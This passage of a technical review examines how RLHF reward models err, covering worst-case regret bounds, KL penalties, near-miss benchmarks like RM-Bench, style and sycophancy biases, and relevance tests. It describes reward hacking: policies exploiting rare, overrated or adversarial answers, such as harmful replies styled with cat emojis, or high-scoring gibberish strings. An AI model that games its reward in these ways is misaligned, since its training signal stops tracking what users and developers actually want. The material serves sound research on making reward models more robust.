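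Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examine the worst case. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, scaled so that the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. They call a training distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if no reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution can lead to a policy with a regret of L or more.

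The first result is that a training distribution is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every answer some probability. But the largest ε guaranteed to be safe is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. With one prompt, and ignoring any later steps, it is about 0.7 × L × that probability. If the rarest answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and L is 0.1, the average error would have to be below 10⁻³¹ for the guarantee to apply. This guarantee can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

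For a fixed ε, a reward model with an average error below ε can still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and all the answers it writes have a total probability below ε in the training data. A reward model could rank those answers at the top and be right about everything else. Its average error would stay below ε because the answers are so rare, but the high-regret policy would be the best one under that reward model. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many refusals and many harmful answers, but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

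Collecting different data may not solve this. Suppose 100 harmful styles have no answers in common. However the developers divide up their data, at least one style gets no more than 1% of it. Fluri and colleagues show that if at least 1/ε bad policies share no answers, every training distribution is unsafe.

They also prove a version for RLHF with comparisons and a KL penalty, which has two conditions:

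1. The reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero.
2. For every prompt, there is at least one answer with a low true reward to which the reference policy gives a sufficiently low probability.

Comparisons sampled from such a reference policy are unsafe, in the sense that some reward model predicts people's choices to within ε, yet the best KL-penalised policy for it has a regret of at least L. Both conditions probably hold for language models, which concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

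The penalty doesn't stop rare answers from being promoted by scoring errors. As answers get rarer, the error needed to promote them grows slowly, while the training evidence against that error disappears quickly. Under the takeover rule from the worked example, with β = 0.1, an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion needs an excess score of about 2.1 to make up half of the policy's output. It would appear in about two of every billion training comparisons. An answer a billion times rarer would need only twice the excess, about 4.1, but its share of the comparisons would be a billion times smaller.

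These theorems show that low average error alone is not enough to infer a good policy. They prove that a harmful reward model exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. A network that has learned to recognise harmful instructions in many styles may well recognise them with cat emojis too. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and call their results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

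### Reward learning as weighted prediction

If ordinary average error is the wrong measure, there should be a better one. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, treat reward learning as prediction with exponential weights. Since the policy multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(r/β), they weight each squared error in the same way:

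weighted error = average of e^(r*(x)/β) × (y − r̂(x))².

Here x is a prompt with its answer, r* is the true reward, y is a noisy measurement of it, and the average runs over the reference distribution. An error on an answer with a high true reward then counts for much more than the same error on a poor answer.

The analysis covers a simplified setting called a single-index model. Each input is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is an unknown function of one weighted sum of those numbers. The reward model is a two-layer network. The first layer has to find the right weighted sum, and the second then has to fit the function.

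For the first layer, β must be large enough to keep training from concentrating on a few misleading examples with high rewards before the network has found the relevant feature. The smallest β that works doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Once the network has found the feature, developers can lower β to pursue higher rewards.

In the second stage, a lower β lets the policy concentrate on better answers but also magnifies the reward model's errors. Higuchi and colleagues bound the resulting loss of true reward, and one term of the bound comes from limited data. If the reward curve has an ordinary rounded peak, this term is proportional to β^(−1.375) × T^(−1/4), where T is the number of second-stage examples. Halving β would therefore require about 45 times as many examples to keep the term constant, and another factor in the bound can also grow. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual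 loss could be smaller.

The weights require the true rewards, which nobody knows in practice. Developers could instead use the measured rewards or the scores of an earlier reward model. Higuchi and colleagues find that scores from an imperfect earlier model add a further factor to the bound, because they can concentrate training on a narrow region that the earlier model overrates. Correcting a reward model with its own scores can therefore repeat its mistakes.

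The analysis assumes numerical rewards rather than comparisons, a perfectly optimised policy and inputs much simpler than text, so its exact exponents won't carry over to language models. The need to measure error on the answers the policy will produce still applies, because it follows from the formula for π*.

### How much protection comes from staying close

One objection is that developers keep the policy close to the reference policy. If it stays close, it will keep writing the kinds of answer that the reward model was trained on, and errors on very different answers won't matter.

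This is largely right for very distant answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculate that raising an answer's probability from q to a much larger but still small α adds about α log(α/q) nats of KL divergence. They searched for token strings that scored highly on Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The best string they found was so improbable under the chat model Llama 2 that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

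Whether the KL penalty works in general depends on how often extreme errors occur. A policy that writes an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by about one point. If errors of that size have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the reference policy, this change adds about 1 nat of KL divergence. If they have a probability of one in a billion, it adds about 0.014 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. When errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, weakening the penalty keeps increasing true reward.

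The scores of the two reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. But they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked. Limiting the scores removes the most extreme errors. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't need data on every possible answer as long as the learned reward is bounded. An unbounded score for one unseen answer would break this guarantee.

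*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives evidence that training can avoid overoptimisation. It describes reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, where the reward was a judge's calibrated estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so those groups gave it almost nothing to learn from. The run shows that a good reward can remain accurate as the policy changes under fairly light optimisation pressure.

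A penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which equals C² − 1 in the notation above, may give more protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward if proxy and true reward are correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the result to say that the penalty's strength should be σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and ρ is the correlation. This is 0.44σ for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14σ for 0.99. Chi-squared divergence rises sharply when a rare answer becomes common. In the worked example at β = 0.5, it is 560, while the KL divergence is only 4.6 nats, less than for best-of-n with 1,000 samples.

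Another difficulty is that the reference policy only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation doesn't know enough to rule out actions that people would never take. It has to give them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. They prove that, with an idealised imitator, a policy can get close to the maximum reward after some new and easily described event with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Training the imitator on more data hardly increases the divergence needed. When they fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral, an openly available model, it behaved badly in the way they expected, though not catastrophically.

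The KL penalty protects least against wrong answers that are close to good ones. If the reference policy swaps red and blue in the explanation of the blue sky once in 20 attempts, a policy that swaps them every time has moved by only log 20, or 3.0 nats. A policy that always wrote the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found would have moved by about 1,340 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent the colour mistake would also stop the policy from learning most of what developers want to teach it, so the reward model itself has to give the wrong answer a low score.

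## Telling a slightly wrong answer from a right one

Near misses, such as the explanation of the blue sky with red and blue swapped, matter more as the policy improves. Early in training, eight answers to one prompt might include a refusal, a ramble and a good explanation, which even a crude reward model can rank. Later, most of the answers are fluent, on topic and similar in structure, and they may differ in quality only because of a date or a single word.

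Some training algorithms magnify whatever score differences remain. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores a group of answers to the same prompt and computes for each one

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

It makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Because of the division, a group whose scores differ by hundredths can change the policy as much as one whose scores differ by whole points.

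*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat and the score a released reward model gave each one. The last column shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from these three answers alone.

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 | −0.65 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 | −0.76 |
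| Wrong: the same error, with an extra clause at the end | 4.66 | +1.41 |

Training on this group would make the long wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 wouldn't prevent this, because the best policy under that penalty would still multiply the odds of the long wrong answer against the right one by e^1.8, or about six.

### How one token changes a score

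A scalar reward model computes its score by multiplying each number in the network's internal representation of the answer, h, by a weight and adding up the results. The gap between two answers a and b is therefore

r(a) − r(b) = w · (h(a) − h(b)),

where w is the list of weights. Two answers that share all but one word tend to have similar representations, so the gap is small unless the network has learned to make that word count. The standard design also reads the score only at the last token, so the network has to carry evidence of an early mistake through everything that follows.

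The temporally coherent reward models in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* show this process. Their training adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one on the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and one on the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. These penalties are meant to make the score after k tokens equal the average final score over all the ways the answer might continue. One such model, built on the language model Qwen3-32B, scored five answers to "What is the capital of Italy?"

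| Answer | Movement of the score |
|---|---|
| Rome | Ends higher than any of the others |
| It is Rome | Falls at first, then rises sharply at "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | Falls as the addition begins, then partly recovers |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | Falls after "Rome" |
| Rome, GA (a city in the US state of Georgia) | Falls after "Rome" |

The model distinguishes the true nickname from the false one, but it also penalises "It is Rome", which is just as correct as "Rome". In another example, the answer lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the correct numbers after it.

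These are chosen examples, but the method also worked on a test set. Given only the first half of each answer, the 32-billion-parameter model picked the better one 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a standard reward model of the same size. The method therefore helps developers find the token where a score goes wrong, but it hardly changes accuracy on whole answers (93.6% against 93.5%). It is also unreliable on difficult mathematics. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.9 out of 100, while a much larger model trained on labels for every step scored 78.3.

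### Why the labels favour length over truth

Raters often miss small errors. Suppose they spot a one-word mistake in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose at random. The right answer then wins 55% of the time, and the score gap that fits those labels best is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Length is much easier for a reward model to detect than a small mistake. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the effects of length and the mistake simply add, a longer answer with the mistake will score about 0.2 higher than a shorter answer without it. Nearly every training pair also differs in length, whereas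 few differ by one decisive fact, so the network sees far more training examples of length differences.

Checking each pair more thoroughly improves the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, then measured how much each set improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. Adding notes on what a good answer to each prompt would need raised it to 72.1. When annotators could also check claims with search engines and strong language models, it reached 74.2. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain may be due to chance, but the third is much too large to be.

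### RM-Bench

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models on small differences by having labellers make minimal edits that improved a summary. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when an improving edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

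Many later benchmarks paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the stronger model's style. Formatting sometimes also revealed which answer was preferred. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in the mathematics part of RewardBench, the most widely used of these tests, the preferred solution often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading.

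RM-Bench closes off these shortcuts. It has 1,327 prompts, and for about four in five of them the same model, GPT-4o, writes both answers. How the wrong answer arises depends on the subject:

- **Chat (129 prompts).** GPT-4o writes a correct answer, then a special prompt induces it to insert factual errors. People check that the first version is correct and that the second really contains an error.
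- **Mathematics (529) and code (228).** GPT-4o answers each prompt several times, and the researchers keep one right and one wrong answer, using reference solutions or automatic program tests to tell them apart.
- **Safety (441).** For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the wrong answer is a needless refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, the right answer is a refusal, and a different model with its safeguards removed writes the wrong one.

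Strictly speaking, therefore, only the chat pairs are edited near misses. A right and a wrong solution to a math problem may differ in many steps, and a refusal looks nothing like a set of instructions.

GPT-4o then rewrites each answer to give three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, a correct answer averages 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

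| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Random guessing scores 50% on every split. A reward model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on the easy pairings and 0% on the hard ones.

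Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 46.6% of the hard pairings. On hard pairings in mathematics it was right on 28.4%, so it gave the wrong solution the higher score about seven times in ten when that solution had the richer style. Benchmark scores have since risen a great deal.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
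|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, with more training pairs | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 for a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5, slightly below the 92.8 of the much smaller Skywork model.

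The splits help explain where an improvement comes from. Suppose the right answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's by c, for the difference in content, plus s if the right answer has the richer style, or minus s if the wrong one does. The reward model is correct when c + s is positive on an easy pairing, c on a normal one and c − s on a hard one. Reducing s raises accuracy on the hard pairings, lowers it on the easy ones and leaves it unchanged on the normal ones, so a gain on all three must come from scoring content more accurately.

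Wang and colleagues produced almost exactly the first pattern. To weaken the preference for style, they changed how much each training pair counted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairings, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, and slipped from 70.6% to 69.1% on the normal ones. Their reward model relied less on style but was no better at detecting errors. The Skywork models of 2025 improved on all three kinds of pairing, which suggests that they learned to detect more errors.

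The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on the same 26 million pairs are 16 points apart on the hard split, so accuracy still depends heavily on the underlying language model. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the right answer from several, even the best model in the family scored only 67.8% on prompts with exact instructions to follow. RM-Bench's wrong answers come mostly from a 2024 model, and current policies may make subtler mistakes. A high score also doesn't guarantee good training results. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, one of which caused the policy's performance to collapse.

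### Biases that remained in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To study length, Fein and colleagues collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to almost 480. An unbiased reward model should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short and much better when it was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and did worse with the padded answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers conclude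 that this can overcorrect.

All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. An ideal reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The next test put a suggested answer into the user's question. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so any switch to the user's wrong answer was a clear error. The rate of switching ranged from 24% for one Skywork model to 63% for DeBERTa. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, but it also followed wrong ones 58% of the time.

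The least obvious bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. For an answer y to a prompt x, and a language model m, Fein and colleagues computed

s(m) = log P_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y,

which is higher when y is more probable under m. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models. A positive result means that the answer resembles m's writing more than it resembles the others'. Across 4,800 answers, all five reward models gave scores that correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to between 4% and 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

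A correlation can't prove that these scores were wrong, because answers that resemble a better model's writing may really be better. But if the effect is even partly due to style, a slightly wrong answer in a style that the reward model scores highly can score higher than a correct answer in another style. A policy that already writes in that style would also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

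Some of these biases respond to a simple correction. Fein and colleagues took the average representation of the padded correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of one to get a direction, p. They then replaced each representation h with

h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes everything that lies along that direction before the model computes its score. This reduced the length bias, and similar corrections reduced the biases about hedging and about the order of answer options. The effect on finding correct answers was small. When the corrected models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Agreement with the user was harder to remove, since the correction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

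In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by choosing corrections to suit each new set of answers. The average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairings rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Developers can also add training pairs in which style and truth conflict.

### Training a judge to find the differences that matter

A scalar reward model gives no reason for its score. A generative reward model writes out its judgement, but it can choose the longer answer and then invent a respectable reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to prevent this by training a judge to work through a comparison in a fixed order:

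1. List the differences between the two answers, with quotations, and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. Turn the material differences into a short list of criteria.
3. Compare the answers on each criterion separately.
4. Weigh the results and choose a winner.

A much larger language model wrote the training examples. It drafted the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the answers, so it couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer it had already chosen. Chen and colleagues discarded examples with the wrong winner or an inaccurate quotation. They fine-tuned the judge on 50,000 comparisons, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more that the judge sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

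In the second stage, the reward for a judgement was

R = R_out × R_align.

R_out is 1 if the judge picks the right winner and 0 otherwise. R_align measures how many of the larger model's reference reasons the judge also found. Each of the judge's claims can match only one reference reason, and if there are K reference reasons, only the first K claims count. Suppose there are four reference reasons and the judge makes nine claims. If one of the first four matches fully, another matches by half, and the other two don't match, R_align is 1.5/4, or 0.375. If the judge picks the wrong winner, the reward is zero however good its reasons are.

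Chen and colleagues compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge. After fine-tuning alone, it scored 73.5 on RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only picking the correct winner lowered the score to 71.8 and raised the rate of correct verdicts without matching reasons from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, the score rose to 76.1 and that rate fell to 5.1%. When they removed the limit on the number of claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

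This is good evidence that rewarding only the verdict can teach a judge to use shortcuts. It doesn't show that the judge's reasons are the ones people would give, because language models from a single family, Qwen, wrote the reference reasons and checked the matches. Chen and colleagues call their result state of the art, but they didn't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 92.8 without writing any reasons. However, that model had 26 million training comparisons, while theirs had 55,000.

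### Building a near-miss test for a new domain

General benchmarks are unlikely to include the mistakes that matter most in a particular field. A rail company that wants to train a policy to answer questions about refunds, for example, could build its own test as follows.

1. **Collect real questions with answers that staff can check.** A few hundred are enough to start. If a reward model is right on 80% of 300 questions, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the test can detect large weaknesses but can't separate two models that are a point or two apart.

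2. **Have the policy write the answers, and check them against the rules.** Answers from another language model would bring in a different style, which could affect the scores.

3. **Make a wrong version of each correct answer by changing one thing.** "Within 28 days" might become "within 38 days", or the passenger and the company might swap obligations. It also helps to sample the policy repeatedly and keep some of its own mistakes, since invented errors may not resemble them.

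4. **Ask a second person to check every pair.** The error should be real, and nothing else of substance should differ. This person needs access to the rules, because a quick reading will miss many of the errors.

5. **Rewrite both answers in concise, detailed and formatted styles.** Someone should check again afterwards, as rewriting can repair the error or introduce a new one. The nine pairings from one question share the same mistake, so they count as one question when calculating the standard error.

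6. **Report the normal, easy and hard pairings separately.** The normal pairings show how well the reward model notices errors, and the difference between easy and hard shows how much style affects it. If the judge reads both answers together, it should see each pair in both orders.

7. **Add a few variations.** For example, put a hedge in front of the correct answer, or have the passenger suggest the wrong number of days.

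Scoring several paraphrases of each correct answer is also useful. If harmless rewording changes the score by 0.5 and the wrong deadline lowers it by only 0.1, the reward model may pass most of the paired tests but still give wrong answers the highest scores when many differently worded answers are compared.

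## Scoring off-topic answers and text that is not language

A reward model also has to give low scores to answers that fail more obviously than near misses, which at least address the prompt. Papers often group all of these more obvious failures together as "out-of-distribution" text, but a reward model can handle one kind well and another badly. A bread recipe given in answer to a question about the sky is wrong only because of the prompt, whereas a string of random words is wrong under any prompt. Text found by searching for high scores may be just as meaningless to a reader, but unlike most random text it scores high.

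### Why comparisons teach little about relevance

A scalar reward model receives the prompt and the answer together, so it could check whether they match. But in most comparisons both answers address the prompt, so raters choose between them on qualities such as clarity or tone, which are visible in the answer alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, add that different comparisons typically contain different pairs of answers. A network can therefore reduce its loss by learning which answer looks better in general. This preference would conflict with the data only if the same two answers also appeared under another prompt with the opposite label, which almost never happens.

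Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly released reward model, for this problem. They computed the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers in comparisons from two of its training datasets. When they replaced the prompt with others from the same data, the new gaps were centred on the original ones.

This result shows that most of the gap between the scores came from the answers themselves. It doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. If both answers explain the colour of the sky and the new prompt asks for a bread recipe, neither answer is useful, and it isn't clear what the gap should be. But a reward model that works this way could easily misjudge the answers when only one of them fits the prompt.

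### Splitting a score into two parts

To measure how much a reward model uses the prompt, Mao and colleagues write its score as a sum,

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y),

where r₂ depends only on the answer and r₁ also depends on the prompt. For two given answers, let g(x) be the gap between their scores under prompt x. The prompt-free part of the gap is the number c for which

average over prompts of σ(g(x) − c) = 1/2.

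The rest, g(x) − c, is the prompt-related part. Once c is subtracted, someone who knew the two answers but not the prompt would have no reason to expect either to win. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce both answers. Raising c always lowers the average, so a program can find c by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, without training a second reward model.

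Suppose there are two prompts with equal weight, the first answer explains the colour of the sky, and the second is a bread recipe. The table shows three possible reward models.

| Reward model | Gap if the prompt asks about the sky | Gap if it asks for bread | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the prompt | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 and −2 |
| Uses the prompt a little | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 and −1 |
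| Ignores the prompt | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 and 0 |

All three models score the right answer highest on the question about the sky, so a test with that prompt alone would not distinguish them. Only the first model scores the recipe highest when the user wants bread.

Mao and colleagues also used the split to decide which comparisons to train on. At each step, they updated the network on comparisons where the preferred answer's prompt-free lead was small or negative, and put the others back for possible use later. When that lead is already large, another update may only strengthen a preference that has nothing to do with the prompt.

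One of their experiments penalized reward models for ignoring the prompt. They took half of a public preference dataset and added a second version of each comparison with the label reversed. If the better answer had been the longer one, the new prompt also asked for a reply as short as possible; otherwise it asked for one as long as possible. A reward model can fit both versions only if it uses the prompt, because the two answers are the same and their labels are opposite.

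The reward model in this experiment had only a billion parameters. Trained on the original comparisons alone, it scored 52.0% on RewardBench. Adding the reversed versions lowered the score to 46.4% under ordinary training, because the model had learned to prefer many of the answers that people originally rejected. Training on the selected comparisons kept the score at 51.6%. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model learns from ordinary training than of how to build a good reward model.

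The method also helped larger networks. With 300,000 comparisons, it raised the RewardBench average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%. However, that average doesn't show how much of the gain came from recognising irrelevant answers.

### Testing answers that drift off topic

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested relevance more directly in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They made two longer versions of each good answer, one that kept to the question and one that was just as polite and fluent but drifted slightly away from it. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the version that kept to the question higher in 50.0% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Length affected its scores much more. When the same answer came in a longer and a shorter version, one of the two lengths scored higher about three times out of four.

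A slight drift off topic is harder to detect than a bread recipe, so this result doesn't mean that the model would score the recipe as highly as an explanation of the sky. The test was also small, with answers drawn from 300 preference pairs.

To give relevance more influence, Lu and colleagues trained a separate decoder to work backwards from an answer to its prompt. An explanation of light scattering gives away roughly what the question was, and so does a bread recipe, but it points to a different question. The method has four steps:

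1. **Collect several answers to each prompt.** They used 20,000 prompts with four answers each, from different sources. The four answers differ in style, so what they have in common is mostly the subject of the prompt.
2. **Represent the texts as numbers.** A network called a sparse autoencoder turns each answer into a list of features, u, of which at most 192 are active. The prompt becomes a list of numbers, x, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B.
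3. **Fit the decoder.** It predicts x from u with a matrix L and a constant b. The mismatch between an answer and a prompt is s = ‖Lu + b − x‖², the squared distance between the prediction and the real prompt.
4. **Add the mismatch to the reward model's loss.** The new loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + k[s(preferred) − s(rejected)]), where k sets the strength of the correction.

Although the mismatch term has a plus sign in the last step, training in effect lowers each answer's score by k × s, because the labels determine the whole sum inside σ. Suppose that ordinary training would produce a gap of 1.5, and that k × s is 0.4 for the preferred answer and 1.0 for the rejected one. The extra term is then −0.6, so the scores themselves have to differ by 2.1 for the sum to reach 1.5.

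With this correction, the 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version in 64.2% of pairs, though it still scored the drifting answer higher in the rest. Its length bias almost disappeared, and its overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder also provides some evidence about why the problem arises. It distinguished a good answer from a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it chose the preferred answer over the rejected one in ordinary comparisons only 48.7% of the time. Across the 70,000 comparisons used for training, the mismatch also had almost the same distribution for preferred and rejected answers. We would expect this if both answers usually fit the prompt about equally well, and it means the labels contain little information about relevance.

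Rewarding relevance penalizes correct refusals, because a refusal to explain how to make a weapon looks less relevant than the instructions would. Lu and colleagues switched off the correction for the roughly 7% of training data where the preferred answer had a much larger mismatch than the rejected one. Accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. The correction also doesn't help with wrong answers that stay on topic, such as an answer about the sky that swaps red and blue. Developers can also teach relevance by adding training comparisons in which one answer belongs to another prompt.

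### Corrupted and translated text

Random words are wrong for every prompt, so a reward model could in principle reject them without using the prompt. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how corrupted text affects the accuracy of a small released reward model based on DeBERTa. They tested it on pairs of summaries from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues. In their first experiment, they used software to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

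| Posts (the prompts) | Summaries (the answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

The fall from 72.3% to 65.7% comes from the translated summaries. The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues mistakenly attributes it to replacing words at random.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues changed each word with a chosen probability, by deleting it, replacing it with a random English word or inserting a random word. They published the results as curves, without exact figures. Accuracy fell as the probability rose, and it fell further when they corrupted the summaries than when they corrupted the posts. Translation gave results similar to those at a probability of about 15%.

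Even when the posts were made entirely of random words, the reward model's accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. A summary can't be checked against random words, so the remaining accuracy must have come from the summaries alone. This is further evidence, from a different reward model, that scores can depend little on the prompt.

The researchers also compared the reward model's accuracy with its confidence, the probability it gives to its own choice. When the summaries were lightly corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and the two matched better than they did on clean text. Lightly corrupted text may be more troublesome than heavily corrupted text, because nothing in the model's output shows that it has become less reliable.

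However, the program corrupted both summaries in each pair, so the experiment measured whether the model could still rank two damaged summaries, not whether it would score a damaged summary below an intact one. A reward model could rank damaged summaries at random and still score all of them below every intact one. The original label may also become wrong once most of the words have changed, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge.

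They also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using a quantity called the energy:

energy = −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The energy is high when both answers, a and b, have low scores, so the method depends on unfamiliar text scoring low. The energy was higher for a translated pair of summaries than for an English pair 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

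To find out how low meaningless text scores, researchers have to compare it with sensible answers on the same scale. Christian and colleagues did this for one-token answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. They tested ten reward models. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025 and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion.

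Four of the models used Gemma's vocabulary and six used Llama 3's, which is half as large, so the ten produced roughly 1.8 million scores in all. The tokens include English words, parts of words, other alphabets, emoji, blank spaces, pieces of code and control tokens that users would not normally see.

In every model, most tokens had fairly low scores and a few had much higher ones. The table compares two models from the same developer. The averages and standard deviations cover the tokens that the vocabularies share.

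| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| A token near the top | "LOVE", 4.6 | "freedom", 3.4 |
| A token near the bottom | "Hitler", −9.6 | ".assertFalse", −11.4 |

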